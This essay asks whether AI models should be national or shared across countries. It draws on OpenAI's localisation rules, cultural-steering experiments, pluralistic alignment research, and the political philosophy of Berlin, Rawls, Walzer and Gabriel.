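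Vedyakhin disagrees. In a September speech reported by В городе N, he proposed a shared AI platform for the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. He said that sovereignty doesn't mean isolation and, correctly, that few countries can build every part of an AI system alone. But he has a commercial interest, and Russia itself depends on other countries. Sberbank said in May that it was looking for Chinese chips to run its model GigaChat. Gateway House, an Indian think tank, is more favourable and describes a working Russian AI sector with an international alliance of 28 member countries.

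China is probably the more important exporter because its models are better and many are free to download. *Sovereignty by Download*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, calls China's strategy "soft power as a download". A research group in Montreal has already trained a version of Qwen, a Chinese model, further on 20 African languages. Users can test and retrain their own copy of a downloaded model, so its developer has less continuing influence than the operator of a service run from Moscow. The developer's remaining influence comes from what it trained into the model.

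Exports would also divide the world more into a few large blocs than into individual countries. If ten governments bought the same Russian model and didn't modify it, their citizens would agree on more facts with each other and fewer with everyone else.

### Schoolbooks and second opinions

One reply is that countries never had a common account of history to lose. Russians celebrate Alexander Popov as the inventor of radio with an annual holiday, while Italians credit Guglielmo Marconi. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put fixed questions about 21 such disputes to eleven models (five Chinese, five American and one European) in twelve languages, and collected 75,896 usable answers. The models named Popov in 85% of answers to questions in Russian, but in only about half of those in other languages. They named Marconi almost every time in every language.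 So a single model can give people different national histories, depending on the language they use.

In the same experiment, only 4.6% of the answers presented one inventor as settled fact and mentioned no rival, while 34.9% put one person first but acknowledged a rival or a dispute, and 60.5% treated the question as open. Models that many countries share may therefore be less one-sided than national monuments, since a monument to Popov doesn't mention Marconi. A state that made its model as partisan as a monument would undo that improvement. However, none of the eleven models was Russian, and a government has far more reason to distort an account of a recent war than the history of radio.

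Another reply is that several models are safer than one because people can compare them. The newsletter essay *Why Every Nation Needs Its Own AI System* says people already do this, and that the real risk is opacity. The political scientist Joshua Tucker gives an example in *ИИ: кто обучает большие языковые модели* (2026), an interview with The New Times. Asked whether China's parliament was a puppet body, an early version of DeepSeek said it certainly was not, while ChatGPT said people often describe it as one. Comparing the two answers shows a slant that a reader could easily miss in either alone. Not everyone has to make the comparison, because a few journalists or researchers can do it and publish what they find.

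This reply works where people can access foreign models and the models are independent of each other, but both conditions can fail. Asmolov reports that Chinese models restrict discussion of Russian politics and Russian models censor topics related to China, so a Russian who checks one against the other may find that neither will discuss a topic. Two national models built on Qwen may also agree because they inherited the same mistake from it.

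Asmolov would prefer that fact-checkers use AI to set out competing accounts of an event and the assumptions behind each. He doesn't conclude that the world needs a single model, and he insists that presenting several accounts doesn't make every claim equally valid. In the fishing dispute, this approach would help readers understand why both countries claim the waters. But if a satellite had recorded the boat's position, it would be wrong to present that position as a matter of competing accounts.

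## The case for one shared model adapted to each country

A shared model adapted to each country is a middle position between national models and a single model that is identical everywhere. Its supporters want a common base of facts and limits, but would let language, tone and some social norms vary by country. In the fishing dispute, such a model could give both sides the same satellite position for the boat while answering each public in its own language and with its own forms of politeness.

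OpenAI, which would profit from this approach, makes the most detailed case for it. In May 2025, it launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offers governments data centres and a ChatGPT customised for their citizens (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), dated 6 February, explains what a client country may change. OpenAI argues that only a few countries can build a leading model, so most have to decide how to adapt one.

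### What a country may change

The rules are based on OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. It ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override the "root" rules at the top. The lower levels are, in descending order, OpenAI's "system" rules, instructions from developers who build products on the model, requests from users, and guidelines that a model can drop when the context calls for it. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a pirate cancels the guideline against swearing.

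Some limits apply to every deployment, including those for governments. OpenAI won't let anyone use its models for severe harms such as terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, persecution or mass surveillance. It also rules out manipulation, large-scale exclusion and anything that erodes people's participation in civic life, and it commits to protecting users' privacy. These limits clearly forbid a government from using the model to track down dissidents. It is much less clear whether they forbid a chatbot that always takes the government's side, because that depends on what counts as manipulation.

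OpenAI makes further promises about products it offers directly to consumers, such as ordinary ChatGPT. Localisation may affect language or tone in these products, but it "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". Suppose a newspaper accuses a prince of taking bribes, in a country whose law forbids insults to the royal family. A localised ChatGPT could use the prince's full title, but it could not falsely claim that the newspaper had withdrawn the accusation, or mention the accusation in half a sentence after five paragraphs on his charity work.

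If the law requires an omission, OpenAI promises to tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. The user might read that the answer leaves out allegations about a member of the royal family because of the insult law. She would then know that the allegations existed and could look for them elsewhere. OpenAI also promises to mark any information that it adds, so a ministry's statement would at least not look like the model's own summary.

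The *Model Spec* leaves a large gap in these promises because it exempts legal compliance from its rule that localisation must not override binding principles. A strict enough law can therefore change the balance of facts the model presents, and the notice is then the user's only protection. How much this matters depends on what each country's law forbids.

The other gap is that OpenAI encourages outside developers and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow its consumer promises but does not require it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that an explicit instruction can override. The company promises not to use its own hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT, but that promise does not cover a ministry running its own service. The ministry could apparently tell the model to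 defend the government's pension reform, as long as it stayed within the universal limits and OpenAI's usage policies. OpenAI answers that people can always turn to the consumer version, but this is true only where that version is available.

### Estonia and the Emirates

OpenAI's localisation policy names only one pilot, in Estonia. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, the national programme covers all 154 of the country's upper secondary schools, with roughly 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers. Students gained access in late January 2026, after a change in the law gave schools a basis for using AI in formal teaching. OpenAI's *The Future Starts in This Room* describes an educational ChatGPT with prompts customised to Estonian teaching and culture, which suggests that the adaptation consists largely of instructions to the model.

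The most visible difference is in how the model teaches. According to Eesti Elu, an Estonian newspaper in Canada, the students' versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini use questions to guide them towards a solution instead of supplying it. Early reactions were lukewarm. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of an OpenAI report on its education work, gives the student app an average rating of 3.07 out of 5 from 182 respondents. There are no results on learning yet. In an independent risk analysis published by AI Leap, the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics examines, among other things, whether the programme supports the values of Estonian education.

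Estonia is an easy case, because its government and OpenAI have no known dispute over history, religion or free speech. The United Arab Emirates would be much harder. On the day OpenAI published its localisation rules, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI was working with G42 on a ChatGPT for the Emirati government. G42 is an AI group whose chairman is the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser. The two companies were still settling the details, but sources expected a model fluent in the local Arabic dialect and perhaps restricted in content. One person who had worked on the model said the Emirates hoped it would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

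According to Albergotti, ordinary ChatGPT would remain available in the Emirates, and OpenAI planned to tell users when local law restricted an answer. That plan is for the consumer product, whereas a version for civil servants would probably count as an organisation's product, which OpenAI's promise about the balance of facts doesn't cover. Slanted answers would do limited damage if only officials read them. They would do more if ministries used the same model to answer the public, because citizens would then get the monarchy's position from a product with an American company's name on it.

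### Three ways for one model to serve many views

OpenAI's rules are mostly about facts and harms, so they are less useful for questions such as what grown children owe their parents, where people disagree without anyone being wrong. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three designs for a model that serves people with differing values. Suppose 60% of a country's people say in a survey that grown children should care for ageing parents at home even if it harms their careers, and 40% disagree.

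An *Overton-pluralistic* model gives every reasonable answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. For a question *x*, the window is the set

W(x) = {y : y is a reasonable answer to x}.

An answer is reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Both "yes" and "no" qualify here, so every user reads the case for each. The model's response would be the same if the split were 75/25, unless it also reported how many people held each view. Sorensen and colleagues suggest reporting these shares to avoid false balance, though they note that models struggle to do so. Somebody also has to decide how large a minority must be for its view to be included.

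A *steerable* model takes a viewpoint *a* along with the question *x*, and its answer M(x, a) has to be faithful to that viewpoint. The model answers yes if a user asks for a traditional Confucian view, and no if she asks for one that puts personal ambition first. But the viewpoint "this country" is ambiguous, because the country is split. A model that answers as a typical citizen will say yes to everybody, which leaves out the 40% who would say no. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes cultural adaptation as steering, so this is a risk for any localised model.

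With a *distributional* model, the probability of each answer equals the share of a chosen population that gives it:

P(M answers y to x) = share of population G that answers y.

If 1,000 people ask, about 600 get a yes and 400 get a no. This is useful to a researcher trying out a survey before paying for it, but it is a bad way to advise a woman about her father, because the advice she gets is random. A distributional model also repeats a population's harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity. And it needs a target population, which is hard to choose for a product that the whole world uses and easier to choose for a national model.

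The middle position fits best with a model that shows the range of views by default and takes a side when a user asks it to, so that the user rather than her government chooses the viewpoint. This doesn't have to involve a separate model for each community. An earlier system combined a base model with several community models and used another model to merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to give the range of views directly.

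### Whether steering works

A shared model can replace national models only if it can adopt a country's values when asked. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested this on four models in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, using 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 language-country pairs, such as Arabic in Jordan and Spanish in Mexico. For Jordan, for example, each model answered every question in four ways: in Arabic with no country named, after the user said "I am from Jordan", as if the model itself were from Jordan, and as a prediction of how someone from Jordan would answer.

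The score is the distance from the survey responses to the model's plain English answer, minus the distance to its new answer. A positive score means the prompt moved the model closer to the country's population. In the 60/40 example, "no" is 0.6 away from the population and "yes" is 0.4 away, which is the closest any single answer can get, so a switch from "no" to "yes" scores 0.2.

| Model | Language only | User's country | Model plays a citizen | Model predicts a citizen |
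|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing the language alone barely helped, and for three of the models it made the match slightly worse. Prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which it tied with role play. Even so, GPT-5.4's average distance fell by only about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Part of the remaining distance was unavoidable because the model had to pick one answer.

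Prediction is also the least relevant of the four to a localised assistant. A model can correctly predict that most Jordanians consider God very important and still give a Jordanian the advice it would give a Californian. A user mentioning where she is from is the closest to ordinary use, and that moved GPT-5.4 by only 0.007. It isn't clear that it should move further, since someone who says she is from Jordan hasn't asked for a typical Jordanian's opinion.

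The gains were mostly on questions about religion, gender roles and work. Questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult. For example, GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated Indians' trust in institutions and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents reported. The models also did better with countries whose values are far from the English-speaking average, such as Jordan and Egypt, than with Britain or Canada, where the adjustment needed is smaller and subtler. They seem to represent each country only roughly, but well enough to reproduce its best-known features.

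Wedgwood and colleagues also tried three small local models, and none beat GPT-5.4 or Gemini at prediction. On the Arabic questions, the 8-billion-parameter version of Jais 2 scored −0.022, against 0.114 for GPT-5.4. Airavata, a Hindi model, scored 0.031 on India, against 0.093. These results are limited support for the shared model, because a much larger national model might do better.

An earlier experiment seems to contradict the finding on language. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, tested eight models on ten countries, with and without other kinds of steering. Asking in a country's own language brought the models' answers closer to its people's opinions in over 82% of 240 comparisons. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-5 scored 0.835 on China when asked in English and 0.860 when asked in Chinese. Telling it in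 English to pretend to be Chinese raised the score more, to 0.895.

The difference probably comes from what the models had to produce. Liu and colleagues asked for a percentage for each option, while Wedgwood and colleagues asked for one answer. If changing the language moves a model's estimate from 45% "yes" to 55%, and the true figure is 60%, the percentages become much more accurate, but a single answer may flip or not change at all. The two experiments also used different countries and questions. The average gain from language was also small in Liu's experiment, about 0.02 for both China and Germany when the prompt contained no other steering.

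Training has a stronger effect than prompts. For *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) took the survey responses of 100 representative people in each of 20 countries and had language models turn them into about 500,000 examples. Each contains a dilemma, an answer that fits the person's values and one that doesn't. They then trained a separate copy of a small Llama model on the examples from each of five countries, and tested the copies against a different study of national cultures. Training reduced the average error by between 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India. Naming the country in the prompt reduced it by 1.4% to 6.3%, which could have been chance.

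Indian, Brazilian and Japanese evaluators also compared answers without knowing which model wrote them. They judged the trained model's answer more typical of their country's values about 66% of the time. Among Brazilian evaluators, the figure was 58%, which was not statistically significant.

But the trained copies stayed much more alike than the countries are. They kept only about 18% of the real variation between the national profiles, or 30% with another training method. This may reassure someone who fears that models will divide the world, but it will not reassure a government that wants a model faithful to its own culture. The result also suggests that Estonia's customised prompts change the model's values very little, whatever effect they have on teaching.

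The models' answers on gender equality hardly changed. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that safety training may be the reason, because matching some countries more closely would mean endorsing unequal rights to work for men and women. If they are right, a common limit already overrides majority opinion in some countries, and users aren't told. There may be good philosophical grounds for such a limit, but supporters of the middle position have to acknowledge it openly and say that gender roles are not among the norms left to each country.

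### Who draws the limits

A country that adapts OpenAI's model can choose the model's tone but has no vote on its limits. OpenAI collects public feedback, but its staff write the Model Spec and its own departments approve the changes. A Qatari official who objected to a foreign company's advice on premarital sex could reasonably object to this arrangement too, because the company would still decide which of Qatar's norms count as tone and which cross a limit.

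The US government is also involved. When OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, it said it would work "in coordination with the US government" and that partner countries would invest in "continued US-led AI leadership". On 17 November 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with Chile on public administration, training for civil servants and local start-ups, with support from a US Commerce Department export programme. An order from the same department led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. A client country therefore relies on a company to set the model's limits, and a foreign government can affect whether it keeps access to the model.

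OpenAI's need for investment could also weaken the limits. According to Albergotti, an investment vehicle backed by G42 bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and OpenAI's chief executive was seeking a further $50 billion when the talks about an Emirati version became public. This gives OpenAI a reason to interpret "manipulation" narrowly. It may not do so, but outsiders would need a way to test the Emirati model to find out, and OpenAI's notices to consumers don't provide one.

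Supporters can reply that a client country has more power than this suggests, because it can bargain and can leave. In The Innovator's *Focus On AI*, the Estonian education ministry's head of education technology said that Estonia had looked for a European model and negotiated with Mistral, whose product wasn't ready. Estonia then required OpenAI and Google to agree to store students' data in approved data centres and not to train their models on it. It uses both companies' models and remains open to a European supplier. However, these terms cover only data, and there is no sign that Estonia tried to change the limits on the models' output. Critics can also use published rules to show that a promise was broken, which most national projects don't make possible.

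A shared open-weight model would reduce dependence on one company. Several countries could agree on common limits, train them into the model and each keep a copy. But a government that held the weights could retrain the model to remove any limit it disliked. Whoever can enforce common limits on a government can usually also cut off its access to the model, so a country that wants its neighbours bound by those limits has to accept some risk of being cut off itself.

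### Crimea and Taiwan

A promise to state the same facts in every country is easiest to keep when everyone can tell what the facts are. For example, everyone can tell that Russia has governed Crimea since seizing it from Ukraine in 2014. But whether Crimea belongs to Russia or Ukraine is a legal judgement. The United Nations Charter forbids countries to take territory by force, and in March 2014 the UN General Assembly voted 100 to 11, with 58 abstentions, for a resolution affirming Ukraine's territorial integrity. Russia cites a referendum it organised in Crimea in support of its claim, but the same resolution declared that referendum invalid.

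Sorensen and colleagues define an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. "Crimea belongs to Ukraine" has strong legal support, but nobody can verify it the way they could verify a boat's position, and most Russians reject it. It therefore counts as a reasonable answer, and so does "Crimea belongs to Russia", because a significant number of people believe it. This is a serious weakness, since a government can make a claim count as reasonable by persuading its own citizens of it. The definition allows for extra restrictions from above, but whoever imposes them is deciding the dispute.

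OpenAI's rule about the "balance" of facts has a similar problem, because it doesn't specify how to measure balance. Counting governments in the 2014 vote gives Ukraine a lead of about nine to one. But China and India abstained, so counting the people each government represents gives a much less lopsided result. A model could also ignore the vote and give most space to the better legal argument. Each method is defensible, and each would produce a different answer.

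People can agree on all the facts about Taiwan and still disagree about whether it is a country. An elected government in Taipei runs the island, the People's Republic of China claims it but has never governed it, and only about a dozen states have full diplomatic relations with Taipei. The answer depends on the definition of a country, which a model can't choose by checking more facts. Taiwan qualifies if a country is a territory with its own people, government and laws, but not if a country needs recognition from most other states.

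OpenAI lets localisation change language but not substance, yet word choice can change substance. "Reunification" and "annexation" could both describe China taking control of Taiwan, but they imply opposite views of whether China is entitled to it. If a Chinese version of the model used one word and an American version used the other, they would differ in substance even if they stated the same facts.

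A shared model can still narrow such disputes. It can tell users in Moscow, Kyiv and Nairobi who governs Crimea, how the General Assembly voted and what each side argues, and it can avoid loaded words or explain why people object to them. This works in a conversation, where the model has room to explain, but not when a user asks it to fill in a customs form with one box for "country" or draw a map on which Crimea has to be one colour.

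## Whose values a model should reflect

Somebody has to decide which values a model applies to questions that facts alone can't settle, such as whether Taiwan is a country or whether a woman should turn down a job abroad to look after her father. Political philosophers have long debated the similar question of how people who disagree about what is good can live under the same laws. Their answers give national models some support, but less than officials tend to assume.

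### Pluralism and relativism

Value pluralism is the view that there are several real values, which can conflict and which nobody can rank on a single scale. Its best-known defender was the Oxford philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1909–1997), whose own statements of it contain many ambiguities, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, gives a clearer version, drawing on Berlin and on Bernard Williams. It consists of four claims:

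1. Several different things are valuable in themselves, such as liberty, equality, honesty and kindness. Monists disagree. Most utilitarians, for example, hold that only well-being or the satisfaction of preferences matters in the end.
2. Some values conflict by their nature, so nobody could have all of them in full, even with unlimited time and money.
3. There is often no common unit for trading one value against another and no fixed rule about which comes first. Philosophers call such values incommensurable.
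4. Truths about values therefore need not fit together into one consistent system.

The woman with the job offer has a duty to her father and a life of her own to lead. A pluralist thinks both considerations are real, and that she will lose something valuable whichever she chooses. She may still have a good reason to go, for instance that two of her brothers live near her father, even though there is no common scale for comparing his needs with her career.

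Moral relativism is the view that moral claims are true or false only relative to a culture or standpoint. "She ought to stay" can then be true in one culture and false in another without the two cultures contradicting each other, just as countries that drive on different sides of the road don't contradict each other. A pluralist thinks that freedom and duty to parents are values in both cultures, even if one usually puts freedom first and the other duty. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, add that when values conflict, one may be a better guide than another in a particular situation.

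Berlin had two arguments against relativism. First, if every truth is relative to a standpoint, then so is that claim, and people with another standpoint have no reason to accept it. Second, if a culture's values made sense only from the inside, modern readers couldn't understand why Homer's warriors cared so much about honour, yet they can, without wanting to live as the warriors did. Berlin explained this by arguing that human beings share a common horizon, a range of aims that any of them can recognise as worth pursuing. A pluralist can therefore accept that models in Qatar and California give different advice about parents, and still say that a model which recommended beating a disobedient daughter would be wrong in both places. But Berlin gave no precise test for what lies beyond the horizon, so borderline cases are hard to judge.

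Pluralism supports national models only if the nation is the right unit for grouping values. Gardels contrasts Silicon Valley's sovereign individual with the Confucian, Buddhist and Daoist idea of a person embedded in a community, and concludes that aligning AI with universal values has to mean recognising particular ones. But his unit is a "great cultural space", such as the Islamic world, which is far larger than a country like Qatar. The same reasoning could equally support a model for each city, religion or person. Queloz points out that values conflict even within a single individual, so giving every country its own model would still leave conflicts within each model.

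Supporters of national models need a reason why the nation should settle such conflicts. Berlin offers part of one in his sympathetic writing about Johann Gottfried Herder, an eighteenth-century German thinker who held that people need to belong to a community with its own language and customs. But for a pluralist, belonging is one value among several, and it can conflict with a citizen's freedom to hear other views.

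Relativism doesn't help them either. "Everyone should respect each culture's choices" is meant to apply to people in every culture, so a consistent relativist can't assert it. Pluralism about values also doesn't extend to facts, such as how many people died in the square. Queloz quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who wrote that truth in science, mathematics or history "has to fit together in a consistent system".

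### Fair principles instead of the true theory

In AI research, "alignment" means making systems act in line with people's intentions or values. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, treats it as a political problem. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), he argues that developers should look for principles people can accept as fair despite disagreeing about what is good, rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Each of the main Western theories either has implications that seem clearly wrong in some cases or leaves too much undecided. Even if someone found the true theory, evidence and argument wouldn't convince everyone else, so building it into a powerful technology would impose it on people who disagree.

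He considers aligning AI with each society's own principles of justice, which is close to the case for national models. The idea appeals to him because people would live under principles they had endorsed, but he gives three reasons why it works only in part. First, some societies' principles permit oppression, and controlling a territory doesn't give a government the right to decide how AI is used there. Second, decent groups with different moral views still come into conflict, and separate alignment could reproduce those conflicts. Third, AI may resemble the internet, whose basic design matters everywhere despite local restrictions.

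Developers have since shown that they can retrain a model for one country quite cheaply, which seems to answer the point about the internet. But the versions of Llama that Agarwal and colleagues trained for different countries stayed much more alike than the countries themselves are, so Gabriel may have been right that a common design is hard to localise.

He therefore looks for principles that could apply worldwide and describes three ways to find them. One is to look for what the American philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people endorse the same principles for different reasons. Human rights are the best candidate for such a consensus. One person opposes torture because human life is sacred, another because a state owes its citizens protection, and another because torture causes suffering, but all of them can accept a model that refuses to help a torturer.

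Agreement shrinks as principles become more specific. Rights not to be harmed have wide support but don't determine what a model should advise about an ageing father. Rights to goods such as health care would offer more guidance, but fewer people accept them. The same problem affects codes of AI ethics. Gabriel cites a review of 84 codes that found broad agreement on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what those words require. Companies wrote the largest share of the codes, and few came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America.

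A model may appear to preserve a text's values only because the text is vague. In a small test in 2021, Johnson and colleagues had an early version of GPT-3, which no longer exists, summarise texts from several cultures. It turned a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel into an argument for controlling immigration and presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, but it preserved the values in United Nations documents better. Johnson and colleagues suggest that language drafted by consensus is harder to distort in this way. It may also be that a text acceptable to nearly every government contains little for a summary to distort.

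Gabriel also discusses Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Someone who might turn out to be a devout father or his secular daughter has reason to choose rules that both could accept. Gabriel expects that people behind the veil would want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he thinks they would want to keep some human control and give priority to the worst off. But they would need to know what they were choosing rules for, since a personal assistant and a system that runs a country's schools may need different rules. The agreement is also imaginary, so a government that dislikes the result can object that its citizens never agreed to it.

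The remaining approach is social choice, which combines people's actual views by voting or another method. This can fail even when every voter has clear preferences. Suppose three countries vote on how a shared model should answer questions about ageing parents.

| Country | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Put family first | Give both sides | Put career first |
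| B | Give both sides | Put career first | Put family first |
| C | Put career first | Put family first | Give both sides |

A and C prefer "family first" to "both sides", A and B prefer "both sides" to "career first", and B and C prefer "career first" to "family first". Every option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved more generally that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet all of a few conditions that seem reasonable, such as respecting unanimous preferences and not letting one voter decide everything.

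Gabriel leaves open whether a vote should represent individuals or states, and this choice can reverse the result. For example, one country might have 60 million people, 90% of whom want rule X, while two others have 20 million people each, with 55% in each wanting rule Y. Y would win two to one if each country had one vote, but X would win by 72 million to 28 million if each person did. Despite these problems, voting has an advantage over the veil of ignorance because real people take part, which can give the result some legitimacy.

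### Peoples or persons

Rawls faced the same choice between persons and countries in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), which is about what liberal countries owe to countries that aren't liberal. He uses the veil of ignorance twice. Within a liberal society, the representatives behind it act for individual citizens. For relations between societies, they act for whole peoples, and don't know how large or rich their own people is. Rawls speaks of peoples rather than states because he thinks a people can want to be respected as an equal and give others the same respect, whereas a state may pursue only its own power.

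A people doesn't have to be liberal for others to treat it as an equal. It is enough that it is "decent", which involves three main conditions:

- It doesn't wage aggressive war.
- It respects a limited set of human rights, including life, personal property, freedom from slavery and some freedom of conscience.
- Its rulers consult the groups that make up the society and take dissent seriously, even if citizens don't have equal votes.

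Rawls imagines a decent Muslim country called Kazanistan, which reserves its highest offices for Muslims but lets people practise other religions and includes them in consultations. He argues that liberal countries shouldn't use sanctions or other pressure to make such a country liberal. By the same reasoning, they should tolerate a Kazanistani model that advised against sex before marriage or quoted religious authorities on duties to parents, but they would not have to tolerate one that helped the police find and enslave members of a minority.

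Other societies fall outside this toleration for different reasons. "Outlaw states" wage aggressive war or violate human rights, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine seems to put its government in this group. A "benevolent absolutism" respects human rights but doesn't consult its people. Other societies have no right to attack it, but it isn't a full member of the society of peoples. Whether the Emirates are decent in Rawls's sense depends on how much their rulers really consult the people. "Burdened societies" lack the resources or institutions to be decent, and other peoples have a duty to help them. That help might include a model in the local language if schools or courts needed one.

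Rawls's principle of toleration requires other countries not to coerce Kazanistan, but it doesn't oblige an American company to build the model Kazanistan wants.

Cosmopolitans object that morality is ultimately concerned with individual persons, not peoples. They ask why equal respect for persons should stop at the border if it justifies equal rights inside the United States. They would put all the world's individuals behind one veil of ignorance. Someone who might turn out to be a Christian in Kazanistan would be unlikely to agree to a rule barring her from high office, or to a national model that taught her children the rule was just. On this view, developers owe respect first to the user, and to her government only as far as it represents her.

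Rawls replies that refusing to treat a decent people as an equal would damage its self-respect, and that decent societies can reform themselves. He also rejects a world government because he thinks it would become either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil war. Beitz (2000), in *Rawls's Law of peoples*, considers the theory a powerful challenge to cosmopolitans because it tries to reach similar policies from more cautious premises, but he suspects that important differences remain. One of them concerns people who can't easily leave, such as a Kazanistani Christian, who gains little from the world's respect for her people if her own government doesn't respect her.

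### Thick and thin morality

In *Thick and Thin* (1994), the American political theorist Michael Walzer gives another account of what people in different cultures share. He begins with television pictures of people marching in Prague in 1989 with signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". He understood the signs at once and supported the marchers, as did almost everyone else who saw them. The marchers wanted their leaders and newspapers to stop lying and the police to stop making arbitrary arrests. Walzer calls this shared understanding "thin" morality. A "thick" morality is a community's full one, bound up with its history, language and symbols. If the marchers had debated how their country should pay for health care, they would have argued in thick terms, and foreigners would have had less to add.

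*Defending Liberalism through Thick and Thin*, Law & Liberty's review of the book, quotes Walzer's description of thin morality as "reiterated features of particular thick or maximal moralities". Many moralities include objections to tyranny, brutality and the oppression of the poor, each expressed in local terms. Thin morality is therefore not a foundation on which each community builds, and a developer can't extract a universal morality and train a model on that alone.

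This supports the case for national models more than anything in Rawls does. A model limited to thin morality could condemn a massacre but couldn't advise the woman about her father. To advise her, a model has to apply some thick morality, and a model trained mostly on English text will probably apply one common among English speakers. Other countries therefore have no neutral model to adapt and can only borrow one community's model.

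However, Walzer's example also limits what a government can defend as local custom. The marchers in Prague were protesting against official lies. A government that trained its model to deny the deaths in the square would violate a morality that its own citizens share with foreigners. Thin morality is less useful for closer disputes. Viewers in many countries could agree with a sign that read "Justice" partly because it left open what justice required, just as companies could all include "fairness" in their codes.

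### Whether values form one system

If developers could work out some moral truths from others, they might need only a little local text to fill in the rest of a country's morality. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested that models can overcome gaps and errors in their training text because all true things belong to a connected web, which lies don't fit. Queloz accepts that this could work for facts and uses a noughts-and-crosses grid containing a single cross to show how a missing fact can be inferred from others. Suppose the text says that the cross isn't in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row, but never says whether it is in the right-hand column. The cross must be in one of the other two squares in the middle row, so it isn't in the right-hand column.

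Values don't work this way if pluralists are right. A model may have learned that one daughter was right to stay with her father, but it can't deduce from this what another should do if her father is healthier or the job is better. Each case needs a new judgement about what matters most. If two maps disagree about where Paris is, at least one is wrong, but a daughter can have both a real duty to stay and a real reason to leave, and she still feels the one she overrides as regret. Developers who removed conflicting moral judgements from the training text to make it consistent would therefore remove part of what the model needs to learn.

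This is a better argument for local data than most appeals to national identity. A model can fill gaps in Arabic text about chemistry from English text, because the chemistry is the same, but it can't learn from English text how a Qatari daughter should weigh her father's wishes. For that, it needs many judgements by people who face such choices.

Queloz, however, leaves the final decision to the individual rather than the nation. Someone choosing between philosophy and consulting can ask an adviser which considerations count for each career, but only she can decide which matter most to her. A system called Kaleido can list values that bear on telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings and score how relevant each one is. But it learned from text generated by GPT-4, so its scores measure how likely GPT-4 was to mention each value. Training it on a ministry's judgements instead would not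 bring the scores any closer to what matters to the user.

*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes the limit to how developers design current AI systems, not to the nature of values. If that is right, better designs could remove the limit, and models should struggle with facts as well as values. Queloz instead predicts that models will handle facts better than values. He notes that models are getting better at inference about factual subjects, which fits his explanation somewhat better but doesn't show that the nature of values is the obstacle.

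The philosopher Muriel Leuenberger concluded instead that if such decisions are so personal, developers shouldn't build moral advisers personalised to each user. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (2025), Queloz agrees that the disorder of values counts against personalised advisers, but argues that it limits general ones too. A national adviser would probably have both problems, because it is personalised to a country and general within it.

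People may hand over such decisions anyway. Queloz cites an experiment in which people rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral and trustworthy than that of the New York Times's ethics columnist. The advice was persuasive, though not necessarily right, which makes it more important whose judgements a model learns from.

### Units other than the nation

Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, also want to take power over models away from a few companies, but would give it to communities rather than governments. They argue that whoever controls alignment decides which online views a model repeats and which it suppresses, and that the chosen views then come to seem normal. Training on people's preferences adds to the problem by narrowing a model's answers towards the tastes of whoever rated them.

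They propose that developers state whom a model serves and for what purpose, preserve disagreements instead of averaging them, and give the people affected a real say. They apply this to a chatbot that advises voters and a character in a video game. One set of national values would be too crude for both, because a voting adviser that lied about a party's policies would do serious harm, whereas a villain in a game may be supposed to lie.

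Peter and Devlin stress that cultures aren't fixed and that people create them by arguing with each other. A government that wrote "Qatari values" into a set of guidelines could therefore repeat the companies' mistake on a smaller scale. Consultation doesn't necessarily prevent this. About 1,000 Americans helped draft principles for Anthropic's models. Their list overlapped little with the company's own, but Anthropic adopted only one of their principles in later models. Paid raters also tend to give the answers they think their employer wants, so hiring local raters may not make a model representative.

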